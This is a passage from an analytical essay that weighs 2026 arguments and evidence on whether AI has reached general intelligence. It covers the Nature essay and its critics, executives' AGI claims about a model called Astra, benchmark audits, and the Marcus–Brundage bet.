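Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also divide criticisms of AGI claims into two kinds. An empirical criticism is a prediction that a method won't work, which a system can refute by passing a good test. A prescriptive criticism is a demand that an AGI work in a particular way, for example by manipulating explicit symbols, whatever its results. They reject prescriptive criticisms and say that anyone dissatisfied with a test should improve it. Several of the later objections are prescriptive.

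### The 2026 essay in *Nature*

On 2 February 2026 the journal *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, data science and linguistics. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but argue that people can recognise clear cases without one, for example that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

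Next they set out four things that general intelligence does not require, which Johnson lists in an article for the University of California. It doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or mastery of every task, since no individual has that. It also doesn't have to work the way a human mind does or exceed human ability.

Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels. The first, named after the Turing test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, covers gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judge that leading models have met the first two levels, and argue that people credit one another with general intelligence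 on much weaker evidence.

The weak point of this reasoning is that the same result can show less about a machine than about a person, as with IQ tests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had conceded this about law and medical exams in 2023, because developers may have tuned a model narrowly to exam-style questions.

Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) reports that the essay answers ten objections. The table lists six of the answers and the main point of disagreement in each dispute.

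| Objection to calling language models AGI | Answer by Chen and colleagues | What the dispute turns on |
|---|---|---|
| They only recombine their training text | They solve new, unpublished mathematics problems | Fact: how they do on new problems |
| They have no model of the world | A world model is just the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different | The meaning of "world model" |
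| They have no body | People would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent | Whether AGI includes physical tasks |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when someone asked | Whether AGI includes autonomy |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year | Both fact and meaning |
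| They make things up | People have false memories and assert them confidently | Fact: how often, and how predictably |

Two of these answers fit badly with the essay's own definition. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, pointed out that the alien might be intelligent yet unable to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, because some of those tasks involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body a bias in favour of humans, but their definition already takes humans as the standard. They could fix the definition by leaving out physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. The oracle also shows that something can be intelligent without setting its own goals, but an AGI has to be general as well as intelligent, and carrying out a long plan without help is something people can do.

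### Benchmarks and new problems

*Nature* later published a short reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. Their longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that success on benchmarks is different from flexible competence. Benchmarks test narrow skills without the messiness of real situations, and developers increasingly train on the tests or on close imitations. The critics cite medical studies in which models kept giving correct answers after researchers removed essential information, yet became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. This suggests that the models relied on something other than the medical facts.

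Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But such a forecast depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. They also cite studies of which work tasks AI can perform, but these date from 2023 and so concern much weaker systems.

Whether models fail on new problems is an empirical question, and the evidence has changed a great deal since February. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a commenter asked whether machine solutions to open mathematics problems contained new techniques or only applied known ones. Another commenter, citing a new paper on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, replied that the solutions fell somewhere in between but closer to applying known techniques.

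In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. There was no earlier proof for the model to memorise, and a computer has checked the argument.

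OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, published in September, is weaker evidence of originality. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI began using the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Some critics say that language models can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen. A commenter on Leiter Reports replies that interpolation is hard to define for systems that handle many variables. Suppose a problem has 1,000 independent features, and each has a 99% chance of falling within the range covered by the training examples. The chance that all 1,000 do is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. Nearly every new problem would then fall outside that range in at least one feature, so calling an answer "interpolation" would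 explain very little.

The proofs refute the general claim that AI can't handle new problems. They also seem to reach the superhuman level in mathematics that Chen and colleagues thought models had not yet met. They don't establish the reliability that Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for, because mathematical problems are stated exactly and proofs can be checked step by step. Leading models also remain uneven and make mistakes about simple pictures, so whether they count as AGI still depends on how many weaknesses the definition allows.

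It is also unclear what counts as one system. A third commenter on Leiter Reports argues that companies and users, rather than nature, decide where one AI ends and another begins. The question matters in practice because about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes solution for 88 hours. Comparing that many agents with a single adult seems unfair. The whole mathematics profession would be a fairer comparison, but few definitions of AGI set that standard.

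### The charge of redefinition

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse people who claim AGI exists of weakening the term. They say AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and people later redefined it as success on benchmarks or the ability to do economically useful work. Capraro puts this charge first in a summary reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026).

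Defining AGI by useful work is as old as the term, since Gubrud's 1997 definition referred to industrial and military operations. The critics are right that the researchers who popularised the term in the 2000s emphasised learning and adaptation, but those researchers never said how much of either was enough to qualify as AGI.

The critics also rely on Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which depends only on what an agent does, so even a gigantic table of stored answers would count as intelligent. Someone who adopts this definition can object that AI systems do badly in too many environments, but can't reject a system for producing the right behaviour by the wrong process.

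### Behaviour and understanding

The philosopher Edward Feser argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that no amount of behaviour could settle whether a machine is intelligent. He first objects that the definition in *Nature* is circular, because "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that require intelligence. He also considers it too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence could satisfy it. Such a definition can't prove that a machine is intelligent, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't prove that a nugget is gold rather than pyrite.

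Feser identifies intelligence with forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or language normally follows from these capacities but is distinct from them. In his view, a computer responds only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. Form and meaning usually go together, so a program can produce sensible text without understanding it. Feser compares AI to stage magic. We know that even an impressive trick isn't real magic because we know what kind of methods magicians use.

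Testers can easily answer the charge of circularity by listing the tasks instead of calling them "cognitive". The comparison with stage magic is less helpful than it looks, because everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but the two sides dispute whether a computation can amount to forming concepts. The comparison only illustrates Feser's answer, which he defends at length in a book.

A reader of Feser's post asked whether, if Feser was right, there was anything a computer could never do. If there is, his claim can be tested. Otherwise he is discussing something no benchmark measures, and a system could be an AGI by every behavioural definition while lacking intelligence in his sense. Poggio Lab reports that Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, defines intelligence as prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. That makes a language model intelligent almost by definition, and no experiment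 could decide between this definition and Feser's.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects with a version of the stored-answers example. In principle, a large enough table of stored replies could answer any typed message well, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but he thinks this inference is sound partly because we know that they are human and learned as we did. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone is making convincing imitations.

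Maudlin is right that good behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but the lookup table matters less as evidence about real machines. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000^50, or 10^150, sequences of 50 words. Even if only one in 10^30 made sense, the table would need 10^120 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A real system that answers unfamiliar questions well must be using a more compact method than looking up the answers. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, because language models may simply be a more compact kind of unintelligent system. That may be true, but showing it would take evidence about how the models work.

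In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that a known mechanism is enough to explain what language models do, because engineers built them to predict pieces of text. We don't fully know the mechanism of human thought, so we have no similar explanation of human behaviour that leaves out intelligence. For Vannacci, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

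That standard is too strict. If neuroscientists explained every human action in terms of cells and chemistry, people would fail it too, with their abilities unchanged. A complete explanation at one level doesn't rule out reasoning at another. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* essay, also disputes the premise, telling Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose. Knowing that a model learned by predicting text doesn't reveal what procedures it learned. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, similarly argue that people who dismiss the models as "just next-token predictors" need to justify the word "just". Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, adds that commercial systems also run code, search for information and check their own work, so "next-word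 completion" describes only one part of them.

A related objection is that humanlike text is poor evidence when a machine was built to produce humanlike text. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) calls it circular to use the same tests to build and evaluate a system. This is a serious problem for tests of conversation, where a plausible reply can look like a thoughtful one, but it matters much less when success doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Salvaggio grants that code either runs or doesn't, and a machine-checked proof likewise either passes or fails.

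Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer experimental evidence that people and language models can reach similar answers through different processes. In one study, models often matched people's final ratings of how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This difference would matter to anyone using a model to check sources. Because researchers found it by observing behaviour in uncertain cases, the study supports harder behavioural tests more than it supports abandoning behavioural testing.

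*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further than any of these critics, arguing that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that a machine would have to reproduce. One standard reply is that a neural network can in principle approximate any function a computer can calculate, to any accuracy. That reply is incomplete, because training may not find a suitable network. But the argument for impossibility also needs the premise that matching human abilities requires modelling the system that produces them in humans, and chess programs beat the world champion without a model of the champion's brain.

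### Learning and creativity

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the entire internet. It would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Current models clearly fail this test, but so do humans, so Bach's description fits a superhuman learner better than a human-level AGI.

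A more modest version would require a machine to learn about as efficiently as a person. The chess comparison in *Nature* doesn't fully answer this requirement. Two masters may play equally well today, but the one who learned chess in a year will probably learn the next game sooner. Chollet's definition of intelligence is based on this difference in learning efficiency.

How much data a model needs in its original training is also separate from how quickly the trained model learns something new. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People start with advantages too, since evolution shaped their brains over millions of years. Whether either kind of preparation should count against the learner depends on the purpose of the definition. An employer would care mainly about the next task, while a scientist comparing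 ways of learning would want to count all the preparation.

Ben Goertzel told Musser in September that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But Goertzel has decades of experience in AI research, and a system that could do whatever he can do would exceed the human level in most definitions. The new construction in the Unique Games proof also seems creative, at least in mathematics. Goertzel spoke before OpenAI released the proof and was describing his own work with Astra, which may still be a fair guide to what an ordinary user gets.

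The most important remaining gap is in continued learning. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a model like OpenAI's o3 could not gain new skills from experience unless its developer updated its training. To check whether notes and long contexts make up for this, testers could give a system a month of unfamiliar work and compare its improvement with a new employee's.

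Even a clear result would leave a dispute over what "AGI" means. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great difficulty forming new memories but whom he would still call generally intelligent. By that standard, a system could lack this ability and still be an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AGI must match a healthy, well-educated adult in every major ability, which rules out a system that can't retain what it learns. Chen and colleagues require "almost all" human tasks, which leaves open whether the exceptions can include everything that depends on lasting memory.

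### Whether to drop the question

Several scholars think "Does AGI already exist?" is a bad question because it has so many possible answers. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the *Nature* essay, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" can't define AGI because people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools.

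Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, doubt in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that humans are truly general. They propose replacing the idea of AGI with that of a system that can learn to outperform people at any important task they do and can also fill gaps in human ability. The proposal usefully shifts attention from existing skills to learning. But people would disagree about which tasks are important, just as they already disagree about which tasks an AGI must do.

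Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AGI as a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose success was obvious to its builders and whose effects were immediate. AGI has no obvious threshold, and its economic effects would depend on decades of new products, training and changes in how firms work. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Businesses and governments would therefore learn nothing about how to act from a company's announcement of AGI.

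AI Snake Oil also finds a flaw in each common type of definition. Definitions based on economic impact describe the state of the world rather than the system. Definitions based on humanlike inner workings are hard to apply because nobody can easily observe those workings. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to improve the scores without making useful products. These are good reasons to distrust a sudden announcement of AGI. But the claim that such an announcement would have no consequences was too strong in May 2025, because valuable rights in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still depended on AGI.

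In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that the term's vagueness serves the people who use it, and that promises of AGI help technology companies attract private and public money, avoid accountability and resist regulation. One of their examples is the US House of Representatives' vote for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. They advise readers to ask which social or political problems someone promoting AGI wants to hide. This is a sensible question about motives, but it doesn't establish what a system can do, because a company can profit from a true claim as well as a false one.

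Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make the most detailed case for abandoning the goal. They identify six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- a shared word creates the illusion that researchers agree on a goal;
- vague concepts lead to experiments that can't refute anything;
- choices about values look like purely technical ones;
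- money, fashion or luck determines which goals researchers pursue;
- the promise of a general tool lets developers postpone deciding what it is for;
- affected communities and experts from other fields have little say.

They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of a single one, and involving more people in choosing them. A hospital, for example, could measure whether a system reduces prescription errors without deciding whether the system is generally intelligent.

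Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out that better definitions would avoid the traps, and they give Levels of AGI as an example of a careful attempt. But they think the words "general" and "intelligence" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them, and that having a single unifying goal conflicts with having many goals.

Their own comparisons suggest a stronger answer than better definitions alone, which is that contested ideas can still be worth studying. They note that privacy and fairness are also contested, and that "health", like "intelligence", involves judgements about what is desirable. Researchers still study all of these. Doctors have no single test for health, but they measure blood pressure and kidney function, and they would miss serious illnesses if they checked only the organ a patient complained about. Breadth in AI needs study for a similar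 reason. A hospital's trial can show whether a system handles prescriptions well, but not whether it can also write malicious software or run a business. Someone has to test systems across many abilities, including ones that no customer has asked about.

This answer supports measuring generality, but it doesn't require a date for AGI's arrival or make AGI the main goal of research. A cognitive profile with separate scores would measure generality without a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers could also stop using the term, but companies would probably keep using it, and fewer independent experts would challenge what they meant by it.

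## The 2026 claims of AGI by company leaders, checked against proposed tests

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made the best-known claims of AGI in 2026. What they meant by AGI changed from one statement to the next, and in September neither defined the term.

### Huang's billion-dollar company

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to Huang that an AI would be AGI if it could build a company worth $1 billion, and asked whether this might happen within five to 20 years. According to Fortune (2026), Huang answered "I think it's now", and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable. R&D World reports that Huang had in mind an AI agent whose app briefly goes viral and then "kind of dies away". He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

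This is a much narrower standard than most definitions of AGI, since a successful business may need only some human abilities. AI could also meet it by luck. If a million agents each released an app, a single hit would meet the standard, however badly the other apps did.

In 2023, Huang had defined AGI differently, as software that could do reasonably well on tests approximating normal human intelligence, and expected it within five years, according to HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*. On Nvidia's earnings call in late August 2026, he said AGI had already arrived "for many tasks" but called such milestones "kind of senseless", according to TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough*. He preferred to ask whether AI was doing useful work and generating "profitable tokens".

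Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it benefits when people expect a lot from AI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, puts its latest quarterly revenue at $96 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. In *Jensen Huang is out* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026), Gary Marcus describes how Nvidia also invests in OpenAI and other companies that spend the money on its chips. If people believe that AGI has arrived, those companies could raise more money and buy more chips.

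### Brockman's "70 to 80%"

That spring Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. R&D World takes this as an estimate of how close AGI was, but it is unclear what the percentage measures. It could be the share of tasks that AI can do, the share of the research already finished, or Brockman's confidence that AGI exists.

His forecast was clearer. He expected that within a couple of years AI would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, while remaining uneven. This implies a minimum level of performance across a wide range of tasks, which is more demanding than Huang's test of a billion-dollar company, but it leaves out everything people do away from a screen.

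It also matches what OpenAI was trying to sell. According to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the company had dropped video generation and was building a "superapp" for coding, chat and browsing, with AI that could operate the user's computer. Brockman said in the same interview that text models were definitely going to lead to AGI, which also defended the company's decision to concentrate on them.

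### The September statements

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He thought people might later say that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Information Age reports that he emphasised Astra's ability to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. This fits his spring forecast, but he did not say how well a system must do such work to count as AGI.

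OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". This claim compares it with other AI models, and a model can be the best available without matching people.

Huang followed with a post on Sunday 6 September, saying that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and that AGI had arrived. Roytburg reports that Huang deleted an earlier version that gave the number as 300,000. The Next Web (2026) calls the post the most unequivocal statement yet from the head of such a large company that a specific model qualifies as AGI, and notes that Nvidia didn't build the model. Nvidia did supply the hardware, however, so the post also advertised Huang's own product.

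Huang did not mention the billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build one, but that this remained hypothetical until someone used an AI model to do it or an agent did it alone. So no one had shown that Astra met the one specific standard Huang had accepted that year.

Business Today reports that Brockman replied to Huang that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". This wording makes his claim very hard to test, because a weakness in any one model wouldn't count against it.

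OpenAI was preparing to go public, according to HotNews, so it also had a financial interest in how people saw the launch. Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". The company could benefit from excitement over AGI without committing to a definition.

### The AGI Society's audit

Neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so on 10 September the AGI Society, which publishes research on general intelligence, compared Astra's public results with tests that researchers had proposed. The table gives the main scores in the audit.

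| Test | Ability it concerns | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Doing realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Doing technical work by typing commands | 57.9% |
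| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answering expert academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating workflows with several steps | 41.4% |

The scores on computer work matter most for Brockman's idea of AGI and for the autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires. Business Standard explains that such tasks require a model to keep track of a goal through many decisions and corrections. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks. If a job required three such tasks in a row and failures were independent, Astra would complete it 38% of the time (0.726³ ≈ 0.38).

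Of these seven scores, the audit gives a human comparison only for ARC-AGI-3, so the others don't show how Astra compares with people.

The evidence on the older proposals is weaker. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the audit relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also states that nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

Several of the proposals it discusses would need very different evidence from these scores. The coffee test requires a robot. The robot student test requires years of classes, and Astra had been out for only a week. In another proposal, the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a system's engineers know what objects a room contains but not what problem the system must solve with them.

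The direct evidence covered only part of the general ability that Brockman and Huang claimed, though the lack of a result doesn't mean that Astra would fail.

### Giving credit to the right system

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem two days before the audit. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised it (rewrote it in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step) and verified it.

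The two jobs require different abilities. The internal model had to discover an argument that mathematicians had failed to find, whereas Astra started with the argument and filled in the details that mathematicians normally leave out. Formalising such a proof is impressive, but it doesn't show that Astra could have discovered it. The proof is strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics but much weaker evidence that Astra is AGI.

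When one model replaces another, the new model can also be wrongly credited with the old one's results. In the Turing test experiments, people judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human in most of its games. Astra may behave differently in conversation, since newer models don't improve at everything.

Critics can make the same mistake. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His example was asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. That is a fair complaint about GPT-5.6 but weak evidence about Astra, which was faster and more accurate at computer use.

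Combining results from several models can make a company's AI look more general than any system it has built. Suppose one model passes the first six tasks in a test of ten, and another passes the last six. Together they cover all ten tasks, but neither would pass the test if it required eight. The company could build a product that sends each task to the better model, and testers could treat that product as a single system. They would still have to test it, because it might send some tasks to the wrong model.

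### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two agree that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

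They describe four tasks as suitable for ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability and four as being at the limits of the most capable humans. The table groups the tasks in that order.

| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately |
| | Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts |
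| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable humans | Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction |
| | Write Oscar-quality screenplays |
| | Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries |
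| | Convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A system that passed every task at the first two levels would score only six. To reach eight, it would also need two abilities that very few people have, so almost every human would fail. One reader commented on the post by Marcus and Brundage that writing such books or screenplays, or making such discoveries, would go well beyond AGI and come close to superintelligence. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" definition concrete, but that definition appeared ten months after the bet, and few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-quality screenplay.

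Success on eight of the bet's ten tasks, the threshold, would be strong evidence for AGI, but a system that succeeded on only six or seven could still meet many definitions of it. The ARC-AGI tests are almost the opposite, because they provide stronger evidence against a claim of AGI than for it.

Marcus estimated on 6 September that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI*. *2025 in AI predictions* records his earlier forecast that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025. Marcus is a party to the bet, but a panel of judges whom he and Brundage choose by mutual agreement decides the outcome. The terms don't name the judges, and there appears to be no official count yet.

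The panel's count could be much higher than Marcus's, because the judges have to decide what is technically feasible at a modest cost. The terms suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task could count even if nobody had adapted a system to it.

Astra's results are most relevant to two of the tasks. Its performance on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can learn simple new games quickly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that it can finish the puzzle game Portal in a few hours. But Portal came out in 2007, so Astra's training data may include guides to it. A better test would use complex commercial games released after Astra was trained.

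Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence that it can do the task of formalising mathematics. However, the test suggested in the clarified terms is demanding, because a system would have to formalise 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and succeed on all 20. A system that could formalise 95% of such papers would pass about 36% of the time if its failures were independent (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

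The judges might also accept the Navier–Stokes proof as a Nobel-quality discovery, but they would then have to credit it to the internal model. Marcus and Brundage rule out using ten completely separate systems but allow some adaptation to each task. They don't say whether two or three systems could share the work. The judges can consider how general the successful systems are, so their decision may not depend only on the number of tasks.

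### What outside evaluators found

LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that two independent testing firms, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, found no major advance overall, despite Astra's launch scores. They did find that Astra was especially good at programming as an agent and made things up much less often. Tom's Hardware reports that Astra was about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, where Fable 5.1 kept first place. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its overall ability would therefore have to explain why Fable 5.1 doesn't qualify too.

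Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize foundation, called Astra the best model it had ever tested, Live Science reports. But Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

Marcus, too, welcomed the progress, though he objected to the claim of AGI. In a passage that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds and uses symbolic models of the world, an approach he had long recommended.

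University of Sydney researcher Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to call the claim unproven, but not to call it false, since confidently denying it also requires a definition.

The consulting firm Forrester agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived, but it meant something different by the term, and only in a weak sense. Its "competent AGI" works in a specific domain under close supervision, and can recognise gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them. Such a system would not be "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires, and a system confined to one domain would not be general by most definitions.

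Halperin proposes looking instead at financial markets, especially real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise real rates by about one point. If investors expected AI to soon produce growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's launch had little effect. Roytburg also cites research by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major model releases.

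This is reasonable evidence that investors did not expect an immediate economic transformation. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because growth also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI, and investors can be wrong. Share prices are even harder to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, a computing company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%.

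### Later models

OpenAI abandoned its rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to Live Science. A decision like this can leave the public with an older model while the company has a more capable one. It also makes claims about AGI harder to check, because outside testers can't compare an unreleased model with people unless the company gives them access.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach outside testers, and its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter closed the small gap that GPT-6 Astra had left. That score doesn't show whether the model can pass the coffee test or learn continuously for months. If the definition of AGI included those abilities, a claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is AGI would need separate evidence for each.
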